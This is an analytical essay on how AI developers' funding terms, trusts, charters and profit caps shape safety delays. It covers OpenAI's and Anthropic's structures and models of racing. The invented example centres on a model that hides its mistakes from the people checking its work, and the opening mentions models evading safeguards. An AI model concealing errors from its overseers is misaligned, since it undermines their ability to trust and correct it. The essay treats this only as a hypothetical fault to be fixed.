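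Near misses could help researchers compare the safety of AI developers, as incidents helped Rose study airline safety. A developer might report each time a model evaded a safeguard or a test failed to catch a dangerous ability. But the developers that looked hardest would report the most, and those worried about their next funding round would have a reason to look less. The counts would be comparable only if someone outside the companies decided what they had to report and checked that they reported it.

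## Trusts, charters and profit caps as protection against funders

With no regulator supervising them closely, some AI developers have tried to restrain their funders through their own legal structures. Weiss calls this "aligned structuring" and treats OpenAI and Anthropic as its pioneers. They have used five main devices, each meant to limit one of the ways a funder can influence a developer.

- Nonprofit control puts a charity in charge of the company that takes investors' money, which leaves investors with few control rights or none.
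- Outside trustees choose some or all of the directors but have no financial stake in the company. This also keeps control rights away from funders.
- Shares without votes give an investor a return claim but almost no control rights.
- Public benefit status leaves the return claim in place but lets directors give it less weight, because they must also consider the company's public purpose.
- A profit cap limits the return claim itself. Profits above the ceiling go to someone else.

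Trusts, charters and profit caps don't make funders willing to wait longer for returns, or make the developer less dependent on them. A developer that runs on a cloud company's data centres still needs them even if its trustees keep that company off the board.

### OpenAI's profit cap in numbers

In 2019, OpenAI set up a company for investors that capped the profits of both investors and employees. Any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment. Later investors had lower caps, and press reports said the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion was 20 times.

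Suppose an early investor put in $10 million and can therefore receive at most $1 billion. The table compares two plans the company might follow while it is young and two it might follow after it has succeeded.

| Plan | Average value of the stake without a cap | Average value with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Young company, careful plan: 10% chance of $1 billion, otherwise nothing | $100 million | $100 million |
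| Young company, fast plan: 2% chance of $10 billion, otherwise nothing | $200 million | $20 million |
| Successful company, release now: a certain $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| Successful company, long safety programme first: equal chances of $700 million and $2 billion | $1.35 billion | $850 million |

Without a cap, the investor in the young company prefers the fast plan because it is worth twice as much as the careful one. With the cap, the fast plan is worth only a fifth as much as the careful one, because the investor can't collect the extreme gain that made the gamble attractive.

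For the successful company, the cap works against safety. The safety programme reduces sales now but might make the product far more valuable later. An uncapped investor would wait, but the capped investor prefers to release now because half of the $2 billion would go to the nonprofit. Weiss makes the general objection that holders with a capped return gain less from future growth, so they are less willing to give up present value for it, even when stricter safety standards would produce that growth.

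The objection is strongest when a stake is close to its ceiling. If the same stake would be worth $3 billion without a cap, a safety delay that cost the company a third of its value would cost the investor nothing. But an investor near the ceiling also has a reason to want the money soon, since waiting can hardly increase it. When a stake is far below the ceiling, the cap has little effect on the investor's incentives either way, and some critics thought a cap of 100 times the investment was too high to matter.

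A cap does even less to restrain a partner that profits through sales. Microsoft, for example, also earned money by renting computers to OpenAI and selling OpenAI's models, and the cap didn't apply to that income. Other investors can also earn uncapped income if they own a company that does business with the developer.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was in an unusually strong position when it dismissed Sam Altman. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, and most of its members owned no shares. Bylaws from 2016 gave the board alone the power to appoint and remove directors, although Weiss notes it is unclear how far those rules still applied. No investor, including Microsoft, could vote to reverse the decision.

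The board nevertheless reversed its decision within five days, under pressure from investors, Microsoft and employees who threatened to quit. The employees had a share in the company's future profits, which would be worth little if OpenAI collapsed. They could also plausibly move to Microsoft, which had computing power, a licence to OpenAI's technology and a new team for Altman to lead.

This left the board in a worse position than the managers in Weiss's example of withheld funding, who at least end a harmful project if they let their company close. If OpenAI's staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, they could have continued much the same work there with no nonprofit in charge. Even a director who cared only about safety might have given in to prevent that.

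Most of the directors who had wanted Altman out were then replaced. In a later lawsuit, Musk alleged that Altman "hand-picked" the new members and that Microsoft "blessed" them, but an opponent's claim in court doesn't establish who chose them.

The profit cap didn't prevent any of this. Microsoft's cap was high enough that it still had a lot to lose. The employees may have acted out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their shares or a belief that the board was wrong, but the outcome would have been the same.

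The crisis shows that full legal control can fail within a week, but it was an extreme test. By removing a popular chief executive, OpenAI's board immediately put the whole company at risk. Delaying one model for three months would have given employees much less reason to leave. Nobody knows whether the board could have done that against Microsoft's wishes.

### What OpenAI's foundation kept in 2025

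Investors also helped end OpenAI's profit cap. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that the company's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on it changing its structure and removing the cap within two years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have full control.

In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, legal scholars and former insiders, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block OpenAI's restructuring plan. Their open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, argued that the plan would remove most of the safeguards OpenAI had called important. OpenAI revised the plan in May, and the nonprofit kept control. The restructuring took effect in October, after both attorneys general indicated they wouldn't object to the terms OpenAI had shown them.

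The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of the business, OpenAI Group. Critics still dispute how much control this gives the nonprofit in practice. In February 2026 the foundation's board included Altman, who runs the company it is supposed to oversee.

The investors appear to have got the cap removed. OpenAI announced that all shareholders now own ordinary shares that grow in value with the company, though the letter's organisers complained that it hadn't disclosed what had happened to the caps. The new terms valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, while its returns had reportedly been capped at $92 billion before. The cap on Microsoft therefore seems to have disappeared at about the time it would have started to limit what the company could receive.

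The OpenAI Foundation exchanged a claim on extreme profits for a share of all profits. Suppose the old caps would have let investors and employees receive $2 trillion in total. If OpenAI eventually paid out $10 trillion, the foundation would have received the remaining $8 trillion under the caps, while a 22.5% stake, roughly what it has now, would bring it $2.25 trillion. If OpenAI paid out only $1 trillion, the stake would bring the foundation $225 billion, while its old claim would have brought it nothing. The change therefore gives the foundation more money in most ordinary futures, but much less if AGI produces enormous wealth, which is the case OpenAI designed the cap for.

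### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic relies on dividing voting power and has never capped its investors' profits. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust gained the right to choose more directors as time passed and the company raised more money, so the trust's power grew along with the pressure from investors.

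Anthropic's seven co-founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to list. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to protect them from outside shareholders. The registration statement Anthropic filed two days before trading began describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
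|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but together at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
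| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors, so it has a majority only when all four of its seats are filled. The founders' share in effect decides who fills the other three. According to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's seats was vacant in early October. That left the board evenly split between the trust's choices and the other directors, and the charter then in force let Dario Amodei, as chief executive, break a tie.

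Anthropic warns public shareholders in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares the company issues, and would keep it even if they gave away 98% of their own shares. If most of the founders can't agree how to use these votes, the votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The founders lose this voting power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

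After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups of directors, each serving three years. Shareholders could then need three annual elections to replace all the directors they have a say over, while the trust would still choose the majority.

These rules protect the founders from other shareholders but not from their own financial interests. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. Even after giving away 80%, as they have pledged, each would have about $4 billion. The trustees own no shares, so they are the only people with substantial control over Anthropic who don't gain when its share price rises.

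### Who can overrule or enforce the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described a "failsafe" that let very large majorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The failsafe wasn't in the company's charter. As loops notes, the charter in force before the company's listing let shareholders convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Any way of overruling the trustees therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic kept private until it filed to go public.

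After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters and carry no share of profits, may exist partly to make this possible. If Mowshowitz is right, Amazon, Google and the public can't remove the trust's powers by themselves, which is desirable in a protection against funders.

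In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive defeated its board with the backing of employees who had a stake in the company. At Anthropic, the founders and employees could overrule the trust lawfully, without threatening to resign. The employees would lose money if a safety decision hurt the share price, but they may also care more about safety than most shareholders do, since many joined because of the company's mission. Their power to overrule the trust is a good safeguard if the trustees behave badly, but it is dangerous if the trustees are right to make a decision that costs the company money.

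The trust agreement also limits who can go to court to enforce it. Sharma reports that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year before they can sue, and must stay above that level until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' special share and any shares owned by trustees. If ordinary voting shares made up only half of a company worth $1.6 trillion, a tenth of them would cost about $80 billion. Investors who first bought in the public offering can't qualify before November 2027.

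This high threshold stops a hostile fund from tying up the trustees in lawsuits, but it also stops almost any shareholder who thinks the trustees are neglecting safety from suing. The voting trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement without meeting the threshold, but they are the parties an outsider would most likely want to challenge. Shareholders still have other legal remedies, since these limits apply only to enforcing the trust agreement.

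### Public benefit status in practice

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. Few startups take this form. A study cited by Weiss counted 707 investments in such companies in Delaware between 2013 and 2019, compared with about 50,000 venture investments overall.

Weiss thinks the public benefit corporation form adds little protection for directors. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly argue that it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Startup investors also seldom sue, because founders would avoid an investor known for suing. Few courts have interpreted the rules for public benefit corporations, so directors can't be sure how much extra protection they have.

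Public benefit status seems to make little difference to most decisions. A company without it could still defend a six-week delay to prevent the theft of its model as good business. The status matters more when safety and profit clearly conflict, as in an unwelcome but generous takeover bid. Even then, it mainly allows directors to put the public's interest first and does little to make them do so.

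Public benefit status has some effect on what a company publishes. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which it plans to repeat every year, measures the company against five goals. The first two are that the technical problems of AI safety are solved and that safety becomes a universal practice backed by law. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith". But Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress, although the trust contributed a closing commentary. The report gives critics something specific to hold the company to, but it isn't independent evidence that the directors struck the right balance.

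### Whether informal power makes the devices useless

Weiss's main objection to aligned structuring is that votes and board seats are only part of control. Funders can withhold money or computing power, and founders can threaten to leave, which may frighten investors as much as losing funding would frighten founders. Weiss suggests asking who is most indispensable to a startup before asking who has the votes.

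The OpenAI crisis strongly supports this view, but the 2025 restructuring supports the opposite one. Investors wanted a simpler company without nonprofit control, and had made billions of dollars conditional on a change of structure. They got much of what they wanted, but the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the board. If the nonprofit had not already had formal control, it would have had nothing to bargain with, and the attorneys general would have had far less reason to examine the deal.

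Formal control also matters more when a company depends less on its funders, so the trust's votes should give it more influence now that Anthropic has plenty of cash. Google and Amazon could still threaten to withhold computing capacity, but they are under contract to supply it and would lose a huge customer if they stopped.

Sharma proposes that, to make its formal powers more useful, a board should ask the finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before it approves a launch. Anthropic's compute contracts would cost about $17 billion over 90 days, at the average rate for the first year. That is about 7% of the cash it had after listing, by the estimates given earlier, so Anthropic could afford to delay a launch. Many smaller developers couldn't, and would need to raise more money before their safety rules had much effect.

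There is no public record of the trust forcing Anthropic's management to do something it opposed. Amodei announced the November training delay himself, so it didn't test whether the trustees could have imposed one. If they tried, they might have to overcome the informal power of the founders rather than that of the funders. The founders know the technology, have the loyalty of many employees and can vote their special share. The trust's control of the board also gives them a small advantage, because it exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement to have an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

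### Whether trustees know enough

Weiss also doubts that well-meaning outsiders make better decisions. People in charge of a developer can harm the public by releasing a dangerous model for profit or by misjudging the danger. Trustees without shares are less likely to release one for profit but may be more likely to misjudge the danger. Suppose that, out of 100 models, founders would wrongly release 3 through misjudgment and another 5 for profit, while trustees would wrongly release 6, all through misjudgment. The trustees would be safer, with 6 wrong releases to the founders' 8. If the founders wrongly released only 2 for profit, their total would be 5 and they would be safer than the trustees.

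Weiss thinks founders know much more than outside directors about how a new technology works, especially before there is a product to inspect. Outsiders may be as good or better at judging its effects on society.

Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In late October, four of the five seats were filled. The trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment that month. None of the four became known for AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

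Anthropic's trustees mainly choose directors, so they don't have to inspect a model themselves. But they do need to recognise when the directors are doing a bad job, which may be difficult if they rely on Anthropic's staff for information. The trust would be stronger if it could hire its own technical advisers and see test results before management summarises them.

Weiss's argument about secrecy also applies less to Anthropic than to a new startup, because millions of people use Anthropic's models and outside researchers test them. But the founders' advantage remains large while a model is still in training, when a decision to stop may matter most.

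The trust has a direct say in at least one kind of safety decision. Sharma notes that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and a designated officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve it. Judging that claim takes some technical knowledge, but also an understanding of governments, markets and rival companies, which these trustees are more likely to have.

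### Who can afford these protections

Unusual structures may put off investors and staff. Weiss points out that outside trustees make it harder for venture funds to use their votes to guard against bad managers, and that profit caps limit the rare, enormous gains these funds depend on. If a careful startup can't raise money on these terms, a less careful one may take its place.

Anthropic's public offering succeeded even though it gave buyers almost no power. Giving founders extra votes is fairly common. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Shares in such companies have done better than comparable shares in their first three years, but that may be because only companies that investors badly want can insist on these terms.

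A startup with only one offer of funding can't insist on a trust, charter or profit cap. The developers most dependent on one funder are therefore likely to have the weakest legal protection from it, unless the funder wants them to be protected. Anthropic adopted its trust two years after it was founded, while raising $450 million from investors who knew what they were agreeing to.

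## One safety delay under each kind of funding, with and without competitors

A developer that can't afford a trust or a charter may still be able to delay a model if it has enough cash. The amount it needs depends on who supplied the money, on what terms, and on whether a rival is about to launch. These factors all change at once in real cases, but an invented example can change one while holding the others fixed.

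### The fault and its direct cost

Suppose a developer has $120 million and earns $10 million a month from customers. It spends $14 million a month on compute and $8 million on staff, so it loses $12 million a month. It is about to launch a model that would raise monthly revenue to $16 million and cut the monthly loss to $6 million. At that rate the money would last 20 months.

Days before the launch, its engineers find that the model sometimes hides mistakes from the people checking its work. They need 90 days to find the cause and fix it, and the extra tests cost $2 million a month. (All the numbers about this developer, its funders and its rival are invented.)

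The three-month delay costs the developer $24 million, made up of $18 million in extra revenue it gives up ($6 million a month) and $6 million it spends on tests. The developer uses up $42 million during the delay and launches with $78 million left. That lasts another 13 months, so its money runs out after 16 months instead of 20.

If a flexible compute contract let the developer return $4 million of capacity in each month of the delay, the direct cost would halve to $12 million.

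Sharma, who proposed the 90-day test for real companies, would also have the finance chief look at promises to customers, profit forecasts and staff pay, which this example leaves out. Sharma wants boards to decide in advance who can order a pause, what evidence triggers it and what must change before work resumes. Anyone who overrides the pause should have to record the reasons before the release.

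### Changing only the funding

In each version below, the developer has the same business, the same fault and the same $120 million in total. Only the terms differ.

- **Gifts:** donors have paid everything and set no conditions.
- **Project grant:** the developer has $90 million. An agency will pay the other $30 million for a study of how people use the new model, due by the end of month 6.
- **Staged venture money:** the developer has $50 million. A fund with a board seat will pay $70 million after two months if the model is on sale.
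- **Strategic partner:** the partner has paid everything, but charges $5 million for each month the launch is late.
- **Compute commitment:** the developer has $80 million and can't reduce its compute bill. The supplier will pay $40 million if the new model's customers use an agreed amount of capacity by month 6.
- **Tokens:** the developer has $60 million in cash and $60 million in its own tokens, whose price halves when it announces the delay.
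- **Public shares:** shareholders have paid everything, and the shares trade every working day.

If nobody objects and the token price holds, the money lasts 16 months in every version. The table shows what happens if the funder reacts as badly as the terms allow.

| Funding | Who can object, and how | When | Months until the cash runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Donors, by giving nothing more | When the developer next asks | 16 |
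| Project grant | The agency, by refusing to extend the deadline | Month 6 | 11 |
| Staged venture money | The fund, through its director and by keeping the instalment | At once in the boardroom; after two months with money | 4.3 |
| Strategic partner | The partner, by charging for lateness | From the missed launch date | 13.5 |
| Compute commitment | The supplier, by keeping the milestone payment | Month 6 | 9.3 |
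| Tokens | Any holder, by selling | Within minutes of the announcement | 11 |
| Public shares | Any shareholder, by selling | The same day | 16 |

Once the model is on sale, the developer loses $6 million a month, so every $6 million that a funder withholds or charges leaves it with one less month of operating money. The ranking therefore depends on the amounts invented for this example. A grant agency that withheld $70 million would take away as many months as the venture fund.

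The differences in timing and method depend less on the amounts. The fund's director may hear about the fault before anyone outside the company and can argue against the delay while the managers are still deciding. Public shareholders find out when everyone else does. The company loses no cash when they sell their shares, so it lasts as long with them as with donors.

A partner with a licence and a copy of the model could release the faulty version itself, much as Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. This is the partner's most important power, and counting months of cash doesn't capture it either.

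### Adding a rival that launches on time

Now suppose a rival releases a similar model on the day the developer had planned to launch. During the delay, some customers leave and the developer's revenue falls from $10 million to $8 million a month. After its own launch, it earns $13 million a month instead of $16 million. (Launching on time would have kept those customers.)

The gift-funded developer now uses up $48 million during the delay and then loses $9 million a month, so its money runs out after 11 months. The delay has shortened the time its cash will last by nine months instead of four, even though no funder has objected.

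For the developer with staged venture money, the fund and the rival can each do damage.

| | The fund pays | The fund refuses |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 16 months | 4.3 months |
| A rival launches on time | 11 months | 3.2 months |

Together, the rival and the fund's refusal shorten the developer's life by 12.8 months. The rival accounts for only 1.1 of those months if the fund would refuse anyway, but it shortens the developer's life by 5 months if the fund pays. The share of the loss due to competition therefore depends on what one assumes about the funder, and averaging the two cases attributes about a quarter of it to the rival. With gifts, the rival accounts for all the extra loss.

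Investor pressure and competition can also make each other worse. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) shows that investors can discipline managers by threatening to cut off a company that performs badly, but this threat gives rivals a reason to make it perform badly. If the fund's $70 million depended on a sales target, the rival could cut its prices for two months and make the developer miss the target. The rival would have less reason to do this to a developer whose donors had already paid.

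### People race even when nobody funds them

An experiment with 338 people supports the idea that competition alone is enough to make people take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

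Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, though no investor was pressing them. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had, and players who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

These findings come from exploratory analysis. The two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance both failed. Players were no safer at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The effect of the opponent's last move was robust, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The players risked only their own winnings, while an AI developer can put other people at risk.

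### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also push safety spending up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over fees. The agencies decide how much to spend on further safety training before they compete for customers. When the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost.

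A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take customers from other agencies. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety improvement would be worth $2 million to each of five agencies and would cost the supplier $6 million. If bargaining would give the supplier half of the $10 million benefit, it would lose $1 million by making the improvement, so it doesn't make it, even though the six companies together would gain $4 million.

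Tsoy also finds that fiercer competition can reduce total safety spending by cutting the profits that fund it. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety training reliably reduces accidents. It fits a chatbot that gives bad advice much better than an AI with hidden goals. In the 90-day example, business customers might well pay more for an AI that doesn't hide its mistakes, and the higher fees would then recover some of the $24 million.

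### When two profit-seeking firms slow down

Fear of a shared disaster can restrain competitors even if neither cares about the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate that neither controls. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or stay level with safety knowledge.

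Suppose a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it advances at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and safety knowledge improves half as fast as the firms can advance. If both firms race, each one's profit grows at a net rate of 1, compared with 0.5 if both pace themselves to safety knowledge. When the disaster rate is below 0.5, the extra 0.5 from racing is worth the risk to both, and they can't sustain pacing.

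A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 1, half of its growth rate of 2. When the disaster rate is above 1, slowing down is worthwhile even against a rival that never does, so permanent racing is not stable. Between 0.5 and 1, each firm does best by copying the other, so either both racing or both slowing down can last. In one worked example from this middle range, a leader that slows down briefly against a committed racer earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced, but that loss is enough to rule out slowing down alone.

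Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the danger grows as the firms get further ahead of safety knowledge, because patient firms give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. The model doesn't include funders, but a firm whose owners must sell within a few years would probably act like an impatient one. Secrecy makes pacing harder in the middle range because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. An outside evaluator who could see both firms' unreleased models would reduce that problem.

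The model's main weakness for studying funding is that safety knowledge arrives without either firm having to pay for it, and neither can improve safety by spending more.

### The parts of the incentive to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of developers' hurry comes from competition. Three developers each choose what share of their compute to use to make AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any one developer destroys what all three have.

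The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. If the developers race, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, it would last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The 75% figure is a judgment taken from the AI Futures Project, so the results describe a scenario, not a forecast.

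A developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes enough danger. Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe, a sum that can exceed 100%. Under the common rule, a month of delay has to remove at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer demands about 8.3 points, which has three parts:

- 0.25 points for impatience, because money that arrives later is worth less;
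- 0.50 points because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates for all three;
- 7.5 points for the better chance of winning the prize.

The 7.5 points are weaker evidence than they seem that competition matters far more than funders' impatience, because they are a remainder. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, calculates that this implies a figure of 8.3, subtracts the first two parts and attributes the rest to competition. The first two parts are small because the model uses a discount rate of only 3% a year.

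If owners demand 8% a year, the return above which venture managers usually start to share in profits, the first two parts would total 2 points and the contest would add about 6.3. If owners demand 30%, the first two parts would total 7.5 points and the contest would add less than 1. The same speed could therefore come from a strong contest between patient owners or a weak one between impatient owners. Even in the weak contest, rivalry would triple the effect of impatience, because each of the three developers would still ignore two-thirds of the danger it created.

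The contest's share also depends on the order in which one removes the causes, as the rival's share did in the 90-day example. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, while removing it second closes 39%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69% and 20%.

### Who gives up compute for safety

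A developer that wants more compute for safety has to take it from its customers or from research on more capable models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines which loss would be smaller. The model has one developer, which starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. The model uses a 12-month limit on delay in place of a rival that responds to the developer's choices.

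Taking compute from customers for safety work makes their service worse now. Taking it from capability research makes them wait longer for better models and for the compute that will be freed when the research is finished. If customers would get more than 63.5% of the compute at that point, taking safety compute from them now does less damage than slowing the research. Below 63.5%, slowing the research does less damage.

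Taking all the added safety compute from customers, within the model's main limit on lost service, raises safety's share of compute to about 15% and lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Spending more of that compute early lowers the risk further, to 51%, because what researchers learn early protects everything that comes later.

The answer changes if research already takes more than 64% of the compute. The developer then loses less by slowing research, whatever customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. Anthropic has estimated that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week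 of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label their work.

Funders would probably disagree about whether to take compute from paying customers or slow research. Taking compute from customers lowers revenue this quarter, which matters to public shareholders and to any supplier with a revenue target. Slowing research protects current revenue but delays the next model, which would trouble a venture fund that needs a much higher valuation or a partner that has planned products around that model.

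### Whether competition sets the pace whoever pays

There is a strong case that competition is the main reason developers hurry. In the example, a rival costs a developer five months of cash, even though no funder can pressure that developer. Players in the experiment raced even though they had no investors. Musk, a donor with no claim to a return, pushed OpenAI to hurry because of DeepMind. If competition sets the pace, replacing a venture fund with a foundation would hardly change how fast a developer moved.

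Both developers may want to hurry, but their funding determines which one can afford to wait. With the same rival and the same fault, the developer funded by gifts has 11 months of cash, while the one whose fund refuses to pay has 3.2 months.

Research on other industries supports part of this reply. In *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, Fresard (2010) studied cuts in import tariffs, which suddenly exposed companies to more competition. Companies with large cash reserves went on to gain market share from their rivals, especially those that had trouble raising money. Cash therefore seems to help a company withstand competition. But these companies used it to take market share, so a developer with a large reserve might spend it on racing faster instead of on a careful delay.

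Funders also decide how many competitors there are, since an investor who backs a new careful developer adds one. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed. Giving each firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on risk depends on the number of firms. With only a few, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra money can make development safer, because firms spend some of it on safety. With too many, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part.

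A developer that can wait may still achieve little by waiting. In Gan's racing model, one developer that slows to the common rule's pace lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three developers. Its rivals slow down a little, but they still want the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a believable promise to go slower would make rivals slow down too. Rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what they would lose in a catastrophe, and nobody has measured either.

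The objection therefore holds for the industry's speed, which one patient funder can hardly change, but it is weaker when applied to a single delay. A developer with three months of cash may have to release a faulty model that a better-funded one would repair first. The difference matters if the fault is serious and the rival's model doesn't share it.

### A cash reserve or a second funder

Most developers have several kinds of funding, and mixing them can make a delay easier or harder. A developer with both the project grant and the strategic partner could lose the agency's $30 million and pay the partner $15 million. Without a rival, its money would run out after 8.5 months, sooner than with either funder alone.

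A reserve helps more reliably. Suppose the venture fund refuses to pay, and a new investor's money would arrive nine months after the engineers found the fault. Without a rival, the developer would need $78 million to last that long. It has $50 million, so it would need a reserve of $28 million to be able to say no to the fund. With the rival, it would need $102 million and therefore a reserve of $52 million, nearly twice as much.

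The developer has to raise this money before it finds the fault. If investors value the company at $400 million, raising $52 million means selling them about 11.5% of it, which gives them a claim on its profits. The board would also have to stop managers from spending the reserve on growth, perhaps by restricting it to safety delays.

A second funder can provide some of the same protection. Suppose a foundation promises $35 million of the next instalment whatever the launch date, and the venture fund promises the other $35 million only if the model is on sale. If the venture fund refuses to pay, the developer lasts 10.2 months instead of 4.3 without a rival, and 7.1 months instead of 3.2 with one.

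This works only if the foundation doesn't withdraw for the same reason as the fund. If the foundation takes the fund's refusal as a sign that the company is failing, the developer is back to 3.2 months. A foundation could avoid this by signing a binding promise in advance. It could also pay early when a developer reports a serious fault, though a developer short of cash would then have a reason to exaggerate a fault.
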